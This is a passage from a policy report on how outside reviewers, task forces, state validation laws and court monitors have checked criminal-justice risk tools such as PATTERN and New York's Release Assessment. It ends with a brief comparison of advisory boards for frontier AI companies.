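The more serious problems were in the code used to calculate the points. The developers had measured age and 11 other factors at release, although prison staff have to score them at an earlier assessment. The code gave people credit for joining programs rather than finishing them, and counted each day in a prison industry job as a separate completed program. People who finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind. Prison staff mostly followed the published descriptions when scoring these items, so they were applying points that the developers had calculated from different definitions.

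When Hester and Labrecque corrected the factors and ran the model again, 37 of its 60 weights changed. They then compared the two versions on everyone who was in custody on November 28, 2020.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in custody | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| Changed risk level | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) |
| Moved from low risk to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |
| Moved from medium risk to low | 2,793 | 100 |

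The old version had therefore rated 2,893 people medium risk whom the corrected version rated low risk, which could have cost them credits. NIJ argued that the mistakes had not affected anyone's credits so far, because the pandemic had shut down so many programs. But the Bureau of Prisons had used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

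In the first version of its report, dated January 20, NIJ promised new assessments for all 14,170 people whose risk level had changed. In a revised version, it limited the new assessments to the 1,745 people affected by the mistakes in the scoring rules. NIJ explained that the attorney general had not yet approved the new weights.

### Could the committee have found them?

The act required the committee to help review and validate the tool, so it had a duty to look for scoring mistakes. Its members might have caught them by comparing the published points with the developers' results. They were capable of this kind of checking, since they had told the Department about errors in an unofficial version of PATTERN circulating online.

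The committee was much less likely to catch the mistakes in the code. A model built on the wrong definitions can still produce plausible weights and a good AUC, so the results alone would not have revealed the mistakes. Hester and Labrecque found the problem by reading the code alongside the data. There is no sign that the committee asked for the code or that anyone refused to provide it. The act's access clause might not have helped, because it covered the Bureau of Prisons, and the code came from researchers working for NIJ.

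A person's score could be wrong even if the tool's points were correct. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a check of the forms that prison staff had filled out by hand. For more than 20% of people in custody, which would be over 26,000 people, the risk level on record differed from the one that the bureau's software calculated. A committee that reviewed only the model would have missed all of these discrepancies.

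The same report introduced version 1.3, which kept the 15 factors but recalculated their points from the corrected data. It predicted about as well as before, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79. The Department adopted it in April 2022, 15 months after disclosing the errors. In the meantime, staff used version 1.2 with only the scoring rules corrected. The committee's two-year term, counted from the tool's first release, had ended in July 2021.

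### Racial differences in the predictions

In January 2020, the Department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were similar across racial groups. On the original general scale for men, the AUC was 0.81 for white men and 0.78 for Black men. But AUC does not measure calibration, or whether the same score means the same risk for a Black man and a white man.

According to Stimson, critics at the Sentencing Project, an advocacy group, reported that PATTERN rated 53% of Black men as high risk, compared with 29% of white men. That gap does not settle the question either, because rearrest rates could differ between the groups, as they did in the COMPAS data.

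Hester and Labrecque tested the question directly by comparing people of different races who had the same score. They found statistically significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The December 2021 report gives the size of some of these differences.

| Group, compared with white people who had the same score | Error in predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Black women, general scale | 6% to 7% too high |
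| Black men, general scale | No significant error for 2014–2015 releases, 2% too high for 2016, 3% too high for 2017 |
| Asian men, general and violent scales | 5% to 8% too high |
| Native American men and women, general scale | 12% to 15% too low |

On some of the violent scales, the tool instead understated risk for Black men and women, so no single adjustment by race would fix both outcomes.

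The researchers found much the same pattern when they tested version 1.2 on the original data, so the coding errors had not caused these differences. The developers could have run the same test and found the pattern before prison staff scored anyone. The committee had asked for work to remove bias, but nobody has published its list of requests, so it is unknown whether the list included this test.

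The latest revalidation report appears to be the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), even though the law calls for one every year. It covers 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019 and reports AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. The general scales still overstated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. By then the Department had moved the cutoffs between risk levels. NIJ said this reduced the tool's racial impact, though the underlying scores stayed the same.

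In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons also announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reoffending by convictions instead of arrests, an idea the Department had rejected in 2020. NIJ wrote that this might reduce some of the racial differences but could not say when the data would be ready.

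## Task forces, validation laws and court monitors from 2018

PATTERN's errors came to light because the law required a new validation, so no adviser had to request one. From 2018 on, cities, states and courts tried other forms of outside review, most of them also based on a law or court order. New York City set up a task force on its agencies' algorithms, state legislatures required validation by law, Utah's courts used a standing committee, and a federal court in Texas appointed a monitor.

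### New York City's task force on algorithms

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms and let the public test them. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history from the AI Now Institute at New York University, describes how later versions required less disclosure. City officials warned that the bill would be hard to carry out, would create security risks and would let people game the systems. A later draft asked for a public list of systems and a plan for releasing technical details. That December the Council voted 47 to 0 for a version that dropped all disclosure requirements and created a task force to make recommendations.

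Local Law 49 of 2018 gave the task force 18 months to cover six topics. The task force had to recommend which systems needed oversight, how an affected person could get an explanation, how to test a system for disproportionate impact, what to do when a system with such an impact harmed someone, and what to publish. It also had to say whether archiving old systems was feasible. The law did not require the city to follow the advice.

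The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers. The chairs worked for the city, and six agencies had seats, including the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, which was then supporting the rebuild of the Release Assessment. Vincent Southerland sat on both the task force and the Research Advisory Council.

By April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed them, the members had not seen any city system. Two of them, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft Research, complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that the city had responded to repeated requests by citing privacy and security. The day before the hearing, the city suggested that it might provide two examples later.

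The members had also designed a form, the "ADS Card," for collecting specific details about a system from its developers and operators. The city had them abandon it at the start of 2019, and Stoyanovich and Barocas did not know why. They asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to amend the law so that members could demand information. Congress had given the federal prison committee much the same right a few months earlier.

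The task force's chairs confirmed the main complaint at the same hearing. They said the group had not reviewed any city systems or agreed on what counted as one, and that the city did not plan to give even the members a list. The AI Now Institute, whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, then compiled its own chart from press reports and public documents.

The city had trouble defining which systems the law covered, because it applied to any computerized algorithm that helps an agency make a decision, and that could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. But task force members could have learned a good deal by studying one or two systems that were clearly covered while they argued about the rest.

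The city eventually worked out a legal review process and showed the task force four systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The Release Assessment was not among them. It may have fallen outside the law anyway, because judges, not city agencies, use it.

In its report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force called for a central body to write guidelines, help agencies identify their most important systems, publish information where the law allowed, and develop a way to assess systems for disproportionate impact. Some members wanted this body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report did not include those powers. The task force acknowledged that it had sometimes reached consensus by choosing more general recommendations over more specific ones.

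Mayor Bill de Blasio released the report in November 2019 with an executive order that created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A week later, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to require annual reports on the systems agencies use. The bill would have restored part of what the Council had given up in 2017.

Whittaker criticized the report harshly, saying in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses* that it "could have been written without a task force convened." A city spokesperson replied in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* that members had reviewed specific examples and that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus." The four examples came too late to answer Whittaker's criticism, because members had already spent most of their time without any. The task force led to a new city post, a larger result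 than anyone can trace to the Arnold board, but it learned less about actual systems than CJA's council learned about a single system.

### Validation duties in state law

A legislature can require a tool's owner to test it and publish the results, which avoids arguments over what reviewers may see. New York's 2019 bail law requires release tools to be free from discrimination, empirically validated and regularly revalidated.

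The wording sets no interval for "regularly" and no test for "free from discrimination." The choice of test matters because a tool can pass one and fail another. A judge could call the Release Assessment fair because it is calibrated across racial groups, or discriminatory because its false positive rates differ between them.

Idaho dealt with secrecy more directly. Its law on pretrial risk tools bars vendors from claiming that their methods are trade secrets, according to a comment to the New York task force in a compilation by the AI Now Institute (2019).

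California's Senate Bill 36, which applies to local agencies that score people for the courts, is much more detailed than the New York standard. Each agency had to validate its tool by January 1, 2021, and must revalidate it at least every three years. The validation must measure how well the tool predicts missed court dates and new offenses, and whether it has any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must use its own recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California.

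Each agency must also publish the tool's questions, the weight of each answer and the validation studies. Before choosing a tool, the agency must confirm that it can publish all of these, so a vendor that insists on keeping its weights secret should lose its California customers.

The law also requires the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to list the agencies that have complied and publish a yearly report. The report must give court attendance at each risk level, how often judges departed from the tool's recommendation, and the tool's accuracy by gender, race and type of offense. Agencies and courts must supply the data, but agencies without a court contract or state money have to do so only if the state provides enough funding.

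The weak points are in what the law leaves out:

- **No independent tester.** An agency may work with the Judicial Council on the validation, but it may also do the work itself. The Leadership Conference had wanted outsiders to do it.
- **No passing grade.** The law sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on bias. An agency whose tool did no better than guessing could comply by publishing a study that showed it.
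- **No penalty.** The only stated consequence of missing a deadline is absence from the Judicial Council's list.

These gaps matter less if counties comply anyway, and some evidence suggests they have. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page has validation studies for four tools: the PSA, an Ohio tool and two versions of a Virginia one. But all four studies use data from counties in a state-funded pilot program, so they provide little evidence of whether agencies outside the program have met their duties.

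Some deadlines were also missed or changed. The Judicial Council of California gives the first validation deadline as July 1, 2021, six months later than the date in the bill. It first released a required report on reducing bias in January 2023, although the bill's deadline was July 2022. The legislature may have moved these dates after passing the bill.

The law probably helps people outside government most. A defense lawyer in California can look up the points behind a client's score and the study that tested them, without a public records request like the one ProPublica needed in Florida. Rerunning the analysis would be harder. The Judicial Council may share individual records only under a research contract that protects people's anonymity, and the law does not require agencies to publish a tool's code, which is where PATTERN's most serious errors were.

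### Utah's standing committee

Utah uses the PSA statewide, and a court committee that meets all year reviews the tool. The Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021) schedules 35 minutes on October 7 for an annual review of the PSA. The reading included the Pretrial Justice Institute's paper opposing risk tools, an open letter to the institute, and a document on using the PSA responsibly.

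The members therefore faced a serious case against their own tool. The institute argued, for instance, that more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for a violent offense while on release. Such arrests are rare in every group, so this figure does not make the flag useless, but a judge who reads the flag as a prediction of violence will usually be wrong.

This was a committee of practitioners. In July 2021 it had 17 seats, three of them vacant, and none of the 17 was for a researcher. The seats were for judges, a prosecutor, defense lawyers, a sheriff, county and pretrial officials, legislators and others, including a representative of the commercial bail industry.

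The committee belonged to the court system, so its access to data was good in some respects. A subcommittee was building a public dashboard of pretrial data. At the July meeting, staff suggested checking how often judges followed the committee's table of recommended bail amounts, and comparing the amounts judges set with defendants' PSA scores. According to the minutes, an analyst also found that about 80 people were in the Salt Lake County jail on bail that would have cost them a few hundred dollars. CJA's council seems never to have had this kind of information about what happened after a judge read a score.

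The committee had already approved updates to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), but they still needed funding from elsewhere in state government. Each jurisdiction would also need its own data analyst to reproduce the dashboard work.

It is unclear what the committee decided in October. The Utah Judicial Council listed the review as a discussion item but marked the approval of minutes for action. Utah has kept using the PSA since the review. An annual discussion is still more than New York arranged for its council.

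### The Harris County monitor

The strongest form of review came from a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. People arrested for misdemeanors sued in 2016. A federal court found that the bail system worsened poverty without meaningfully improving safety or court attendance, and the two sides settled in 2019. The resulting *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, binds the county, its sheriff and its misdemeanor judges. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now leave jail promptly without paying. Those accused of family violence, repeat drunk driving and some other offenses first go before a hearing officer.

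The parties jointly asked for an independent monitor, and in its *Order* the court appointed Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University. His seven-year term began in March 2020. The monitor checks bail practice as a whole rather than a risk tool, so the comparison with the advisory councils concerns powers, not statistics.

In their ninth report, *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*, Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe themselves as "wholly independent" of the parties. They report to the judge and publish their findings. The county prepares the case data and meets regularly with the team to check it. The team analyzes the data with researchers at Texas A&M University.

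| Misdemeanor cases in Harris County | 2015 | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | About 50% | About 80% |
| Release rate, Black and white defendants | 39% and 55% | Very little difference |
| Bond failed within a year | 17% | 25% |
| New criminal case within a year | About 23% | About 23% |
| Convicted | 60% | 21% |

The monitors call the results "quite remarkable and positive." The figures mostly support that description, though the rise in failed bonds is a real drawback. The bond failure rate peaked at 30% in 2018, before the settlement but after the court had ordered changes. Simple comparisons over ten years also can't separate the effects of the reform from those of other changes, including the pandemic. The team tried to correct for this by comparing statistically similar cases, and estimated that the reforms saved $1,191 per case and reduced the share of arrests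 followed by new charges within three years by 5%. Such estimates can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

The monitors were much more critical of the county's compliance. They found recurring violations, some affecting whole groups of cases, which the county had rarely reported itself. Judges had revoked the bonds of people who did not yet have a lawyer, without making the required findings. With one year left in the monitors' term, the county still had no system for detecting or correcting violations, although it planned to hire lawyers who might do this.

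The decree also called for an outside evaluation of the county's system for defending people who cannot afford lawyers. The evaluators finished, and the monitors spent years urging the county to respond with a plan, but it has not produced one. A plan would need the cooperation of the misdemeanor judges, who have been unwilling to give it, according to Garrett and colleagues. The monitors can raise this with a federal judge, but they cannot write the plan or order anyone else to write it.

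The monitors also assess proposed changes to the decree. In 2025, four of the county's 16 misdemeanor judges proposed that magistrates review every case individually, which would have ended automatic release in nearly 28,000 cases a year. The monitors called the proposal premature because the other twelve judges had not joined it, and warned about the workload and a conflict with state law. The four judges then took the matter to court.

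By then the decree was at risk. In 2023 the regional federal appeals court had thrown out a similar case from Dallas and rejected parts of its own earlier decision on Harris County. It relied on a doctrine that largely keeps federal courts out of pending state prosecutions. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton cited that ruling in August 2025 when he asked the district court to end the decree, and the four judges joined his request. The same appeals court ordered a federal judge to consider the challenge in August 2026, according to KTRH's *Harris County Misdemeanor Suspects Could Soon Be Held On Bond Again* (2026), a local radio report.

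On October 5, 2026, Judge Lee Rosenthal refused requests to end the decree. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* that Rosenthal found the requests too late because they came years after the Dallas ruling. The decree has no end date and remains in force, but a higher court could disagree about the timing.

The court gave some weight to the monitors' work in its *Memorandum and Opinion* on Paxton's attempt to join the case, citing their findings that reoffending had not risen significantly and that the county had saved millions of dollars. No court or legislature is known to have used the New York or Arnold advisers' work in this way.

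### Who could compel an answer

The four bodies and laws differ most in what happens when someone with the information would rather not share it.

| Form of review | Who had to answer | What backed the demand |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's task force | Nobody | Members could only ask, and complain to the City Council |
| California's validation law | Local agencies and courts | A legal duty, with no stated penalty |
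| Utah's committee | Court staff, in practice | Its place inside the court system |
| Harris County's monitor | The county, sheriff and misdemeanor judges | A court order that a federal judge can enforce |

California's law requires agencies to report only what legislators specified in advance. An agency must report accuracy by race, for example, but if the figures look odd, the law gives nobody outside the agency a right to further analysis. Members of CJA's council could ask about anything they noticed, but nobody had to reply. The Harris County monitor can bring new problems to someone with power over the county, but six years of doing so have not produced a plan for providing lawyers.

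## New York's tool in court from 2019 to 2026

New York City's courts began using the rebuilt Release Assessment in November 2019. Most of the evidence since then comes from CJA and one outside research group. The score has ranked people better than its builders projected, but judges have often set bail for people the tool recommended for release. For years, the form also overstated how often people with low scores returned to court.

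### What CJA promised to check

In its *Release Assessment Validation Plan*, CJA committed to monitoring whether the score still predicted missed court dates, how judges used it, and how its effects differed by race, ethnicity and sex. CJA would follow released people from their first court date to the end of the case, then use the results to update the appearance rates on the form and, if necessary, the assessment itself.

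CJA also planned to observe arraignments, since accuracy figures cannot show whether a judge looks at the form. Trained observers would note whether the judge or either lawyer mentioned the assessment, questioned it or disputed its facts. CJA had a baseline from before the launch because it had observed thousands of cases in four boroughs in 2018 and more cases in all five in 2019.

The plan had no deadlines, no level of error that would require a change, and no role for outside reviewers. The state's bail law sets no interval for revalidation, so CJA could decide when it had enough data.

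### The first four months

CJA introduced the tool in Manhattan on November 12, 2019, and was using it in all five boroughs by December 2. CJA stopped using it on March 17, 2020, when the courts restricted operations because of COVID-19. In those four months, CJA used the tool to assess 98% of cases in which police held someone for arraignment. Fox and Peterson reported on 25,300 cases that continued past arraignment.

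The tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR) in 85% of these cases, slightly below the projected 88.4%. The builders had expected white people to get the recommendation most often, 4.3 percentage points more often than Black people. The actual rates were 83.5% for white people, 83.9% for Black people and 85.8% for Hispanic people.

A change in policing may explain part of this. From January 2020, state law required police to give appearance tickets for many charges, and people with tickets go home without a CJA interview. If the white people who received tickets tended to have high scores, those still held would have tended to have lower scores. Fox and Peterson did not test this explanation.

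Judges set bail for 15.4% of Black people and 11.9% of white people, although the tool had recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for both groups at almost the same rate.

Attendance fell with every step down the scale, from 97.7% of people with 25 points to 36.1% of those with 3 or fewer. These figures were provisional because only about 40% of the cases had finished when the courts shut down. Fox and Peterson expected the rates to drop as people with unfinished cases missed later court dates.

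Courtrooms began to reopen in July 2020, and CJA had resumed its assessments by the end of the year. In violent felony cases, judges followed 44% of ROR recommendations before the pandemic and 33% in the last quarter of 2020, according to earlier research that Goh and colleagues cite.

### The 2025 validation

CJA published its full validation on May 27, 2025, five and a half years after the launch. California's three-year limit would have required one by late 2022. The pandemic excuses some of the delay, because researchers need finished cases. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) used cases arraigned in 2022 and 2023.

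Goh and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.677 in the 2014 data. The tool's points had not changed, so this large improvement must have come from differences in the people it scored or in how the courts recorded missed dates.

Both had changed. In 2014 judges kept many people with low scores in jail, which left them out of the calculation. Bail reform sent more of them home, and a sample with a wider spread of risk is easier to rank. *From the Archives* (Gewirtz, Patel and Cumberbatch, 2024) explains that judges also now stay the warrant nearly every time someone misses a first court date. Someone who forgets one hearing but comes to the next no longer counts as a failure to appear (FTA). A larger share of the remaining FTAs probably involves people who miss court repeatedly, and a score built largely on past warrants should be good at identifying them.

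Among released people with an ROR recommendation, 90% attended every court date. The rate was 92% for those charged with violent felonies, 90% for misdemeanors and 86% for nonviolent felonies.

The tool recommended ROR for 85% of Black people, 86% of Hispanic people and 81% of white people. CJA was still counting Black Hispanic people as Black, as the Research Advisory Council had advised. Goh and colleagues counted them as Hispanic in their data from 2021 to 2023, and found rates of 87% for Black people, 88% for Hispanic people and 85% for white people. Because the two samples cover different years, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the council's rule. White people received the recommendation least often in both samples.

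These rates do not show whether the tool is wrong equally often about each group. Goh and colleagues' summary of the validation has no false positive rates by race and no results by sex. In their own data, the tool recommended ROR for 91% of women and 86% of men. The missing results for women matter because the builders had forecast that the form would overstate attendance by up to 10 points for women with low scores. They urged CJA to monitor this after the launch. The form judges have received since March 2026 still has a single set of rates for everyone.

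Goh and colleagues also suggest that the tool might be improved by considering the type of charge, which the score ignores. An earlier study by their organization, the Data Collaborative for Justice, found that people charged with felony weapons offenses were more likely than others to return to court, after adjustment for other factors. People charged with burglary, robbery or petit larceny were less likely to return. CJA told the researchers that it was monitoring the tool for possible improvements.

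### How often judges followed the recommendation

In October 2025 Goh and colleagues published the most detailed study of what judges do after the tool makes its recommendation. It covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

| Most serious charge | Tool recommended ROR | Judge granted ROR, all cases | Judge granted ROR when the tool recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
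| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |

The figures in the last column were higher in the tool's first four months, at 44%, 67% and 89%. When the tool recommended ROR in a violent felony case, judges set bail or ordered jail 41% of the time, or in roughly 14,000 cases over three years. They chose supervised release in another 29%. Judges followed the tool's recommendation far more often when it was against ROR, choosing something stricter in 96% of such violent felony cases.

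How often judges followed ROR recommendations varied widely by charge and borough. Among people charged with violent felonies and recommended for ROR, judges granted it to 48% of those accused of assault and 11% of those accused of firearm or weapons offenses. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed the recommendation in 72% of cases in the Bronx and in about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, the share of ROR recommendations that Queens judges followed fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2023.

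In violent felony cases with an ROR recommendation, judges' decisions also differed by race. They granted ROR to 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people, and set bail or ordered jail for 44%, 39% and 29%, respectively. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases, the gap between Black and white people shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 for ROR, and from 15 to 6 for bail or jail.

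Goh and colleagues concluded that judges widen the gap by giving too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the score already includes. This may well explain part of the gap, but their model adjusted for charge, borough, age and sex at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the reduction came from criminal history and housing. The remaining 9 points could reflect bias or details missing from the data, such as exactly what the person was accused of doing.

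The disparity continued after the study period. In 2024, judges in the city set bail or ordered jail in 49% of violent felony cases against Black and Hispanic people and 38% of those against white people, according to Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York's Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). The gap for Black people was about the same in the suburbs, where CJA does not operate.

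### Did judges read the score?

The study cannot show whether the recommendation influenced judges, so Goh and colleagues use the word "alignment" and warn that a judge may agree with the form without having looked at it. Judges granted ROR in 78% of all misdemeanor cases, so a judge who ignored the form and released people at that rate would still have matched about 78% of the ROR recommendations. Judges actually matched 83%. The small difference could come from the form, or from judges reading about the same warrants and convictions in the court file.

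The Dane County experiment avoided this problem by withholding the score from the judge in about half the cases. There appears to be no such trial of the New York tool.

Under the validation plan, CJA's courtroom observers were to record how often anyone mentioned or disputed the assessment. They watched 16,602 arraignments between October 2022 and March 2023, and Gewirtz and colleagues analyzed the 8,134 in Brooklyn and Manhattan. Their article reports what prosecutors asked for and what judges did, but not how often the assessment was mentioned or disputed.

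The observations suggest that prosecutors had a large influence. When CJA and the prosecutor both favored ROR, the judge nearly always granted it. But in violent felony cases, prosecutors agreed with an ROR recommendation only 21% of the time in Brooklyn and 13% in Manhattan. Judges who appeared to reject the score may sometimes have been accepting a prosecutor's request.

Gewirtz and colleagues also compared attendance after judges granted ROR.

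| Who favored ROR | Missed court after the judge granted it |
|---|---|
| CJA and the prosecutor | 5% |
| CJA only | 6% |
| The prosecutor only | 21% |
| Neither | 34% |

On these figures, a prosecutor's objection added almost nothing to what the score already showed. But the comparison counts only the first court date after arraignment, or the second if the judge stayed a warrant at the first. It also leaves out everyone the judge denied ROR, and the prosecutor's objections may have been better founded in those cases.

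Arnold Ventures, which owns the PSA, paid for the study by Goh and colleagues. CJA supplied the data, and people from CJA and Luminosity commented on a draft. There is no sign that any of them influenced the figures. Many of the figures are unflattering to the courts, and none depend on a subtle choice of method. But the study's main proposal is to train judges in the value of the assessment, which all three organizations had reason to welcome.

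### The judges' case for departing from the score

State law gives judges some reason to look beyond the score. It lists factors they must consider, and amendments in 2022 extended three of them to every case: earlier violations of orders of protection, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. None of these affects the score. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension but argue that the law's purpose is to get people back to court, so a factor unrelated to attendance should not lead to bail. A judge could fairly answer that the legislature requires judges to consider every factor on the list.

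The recommendation also covers people with quite different records. Someone whose only deduction is for a warrant in the past year scores 19, and the tool recommends ROR even on a violent felony charge. According to the current form, 17 in 100 people with a score of 19 or 20 miss a court date, compared with 4 in 100 people with a score of 25. A past warrant therefore still helps predict missed court dates among people with the same recommendation, and judges who consider it are not simply counting it twice. Judges did respond to such differences. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended ROR, they granted it to 39% of people with 25 points, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22.

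Judges could also question the attendance figures. The 92% rate for violent felonies covers only people who were free before trial. If judges are good at spotting who will not return to court, the people they kept in jail would have had a lower attendance rate.

These arguments justify some departures, but probably not this many. Judges refused ROR to 61% of people charged with violent felonies who had a perfect score, yet 96% of released people with that score, across all charges, made every court date. If everyone with that score had been released, the rate would have fallen to an ordinary level only if judges were much better at predicting attendance than past research suggests. Judges were also strictest about firearms, although people charged with felony weapons offenses were more likely than others to return to court. Concern about public safety would explain this better than concern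 about attendance, but New York law does not allow judges to set bail on that ground.

### The new appearance rates

On March 2, 2026, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency replaced the appearance rates that had been on the form since the tool's launch. The table compares the old and new rates with the provisional results from the tool's first four months.

| Score | Rate on the form from 2019 | Released people, November 2019 to March 2020 | Rate on the form from March 2026 |
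|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93 | 97.7 | 96 |
| 23–24 | 89 | 95.2 | 93 |
| 21–22 | 87 | 93.9 | 89 |
| 19–20 | 82 | 90.1 | 83 |
| 16–18 | 76 | 83.5 | 72 |
| 12–15 | 71 | 75.7 | 62 |
| 9–11 | 63 | 61.6 | 48 |
| 7–8 | 57 | 52.9 | 42 |
| 4–6 | 50 | 44.6 | 33 |
| 0–3 | 42 | 36.1 | 30 |

The rates rose for people with scores of 19 or more, who make up most of the people the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) assesses, and fell for everyone else. Part of the change could come from a new method. The 2019 rates included estimated outcomes for people who had stayed in jail, while the new rates may cover only people who were released. The wording in CJA's guide implies this, but it is weak evidence because the old form had the same wording. The top two rates, 96 and 93, match those in the 2025 validation, which is stronger evidence.

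If CJA did drop the estimated outcomes, every rate should have gone up, because Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York had added those estimates to correct rates that looked too high. At the top of the scale, released people with 25 points attended every court date in 93.4% of cases in 2014, so the change of method would account for less than half a percentage point of the 3-percentage-point rise. Staying warrants after a first missed date probably explains more of it, because fewer absences now count.

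Both changes would have raised the low rates, so neither can explain why they fell. The two main possible explanations left are that people with low scores became less likely to attend, or that the original estimates for people in jail were too optimistic.

Results from early 2020 suggest that errors in the estimates explain at least part of the shortfall. Bail reform had just begun to free people judges would previously have jailed, so researchers could observe some of the outcomes that the builders had needed to estimate. Released people with scores of 4 to 6 had made all their court dates so far in only 44.6% of cases. That was already below the 50% on the form, and most of those cases still had hearings to come. The shortfall appeared too early for the pandemic to have caused it, but some of it could still reflect a change in behavior, perhaps because fewer people had bail money to lose.

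Bad estimates are unlikely to account for the whole drop, though. In 2014, about 59% of released people with scores of 4 to 6 made every court date, and nearly 60% of people with those scores stayed in jail. The true rate across both groups could have been 33% that year only if about 14% of those in jail would have made every date after release. Such a large difference between people with the same scores is hard to believe, so some of the decline is probably real or comes from changes in whom the police hold for arraignment. CJA could help settle this by recalculating the 2014 and recent rates with the same method.

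By May 2025, CJA's own validation had found that fewer than half of people with scores of 11 or lower made every court date, but for another nine months CJA left a rate of 63 out of 100 for scores of 9 to 11 on the form judges saw. The form overstated how reliable people with low scores were, which may have helped some of them get released, and slightly understated how reliable people with high scores were.

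The points and thresholds stayed the same. The partnership had set the thresholds to keep missed court dates at their 2014 level, and it is unclear where that rule would put the thresholds today. The lower rates are a reason to tighten them. But people with an ROR recommendation, as a group, now miss court slightly less often than projected (10% compared with 11.7%), which is a reason to keep the thresholds or loosen them.

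### Who reviewed the tool after the launch

There is no evidence that the Research Advisory Council took part in any of this work. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) gave it no role in the validation plan, and the 2025 validation was written for CJA. Goh and colleagues thanked many people for comments or help, none of whom had been on the council. CJA's website mentions the council only as a body that the partnership consulted while updating the tool.

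The council's absence mattered because only data from real cases could answer several of the questions it had discussed. After the launch, its members could have asked for the missing results on women, or asked why the form still had rates that CJA's first results had called into question.

CJA did create one new body, the Community Advisory Committee, in January 2020. Fox and Peterson wrote that it would keep the community involved as CJA put the tool into use. The committee brings together agencies that work on reentry from jail, advocacy, victim services and pretrial services. They train one another's staff, look for gaps in services and form partnerships to support people who have been arrested or have upcoming court dates. Helping someone find a ride or a place to live could improve attendance directly, unlike a change to the score. But Fox and Peterson did not say that the committee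 had any part in checking the tool's accuracy or fairness, and they did not name its members.

In July 2023, *CJA Release Assessment* (Hwang, 2023) gave outside researchers better access to the data behind the tool by making public a dataset of roughly one million arraignments from 2009 to 2015. Anyone can now test alternatives to the council's race coding or look for errors in the original model, work the council itself may not have had the records to do. The data end four years before the tool's launch, so evaluating its performance in court still depends on what CJA publishes or agrees to share.

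## Outside boards and reviewers for frontier AI, 2019 to December 2026

Reviewers of frontier AI depend on what its developers agree to show them, much as outside researchers in New York depend on CJA. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Claude Fable series in late 2026. These models can write software, do research and work on a task for hours without supervision. Nobody can check a frontier model by hand, the way a lawyer can add up eight factors on a court form. Developers also use their models internally before release, so a review that starts at release may start too late.

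Between 2019 and 2026, outside reviewers gained far more access to these companies but very little authority over them.

| Body | Part of the company's governance? | Who picks the members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | No | Axon | None |
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | No | Google | None announced |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 | Yes, though trustees have no financial stake | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
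| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Can halt a release |
| OpenAI's council on well-being, from 2025 | No | OpenAI | None |
| METR and other outside evaluators | No | The evaluators, sometimes with the company's approval | None |
| The EU's scientific panel, from 2026 | No | The European Commission | Can alert a regulator |

### Two early company boards

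In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before the members had ever met.

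Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, not frontier models, but its outside board lasted long enough to show what advice could achieve. In 2019 the board publicly recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The public dispute probably had more effect than the vote, which hadn't prevented the announcement, although companies can ignore resignations too.

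### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

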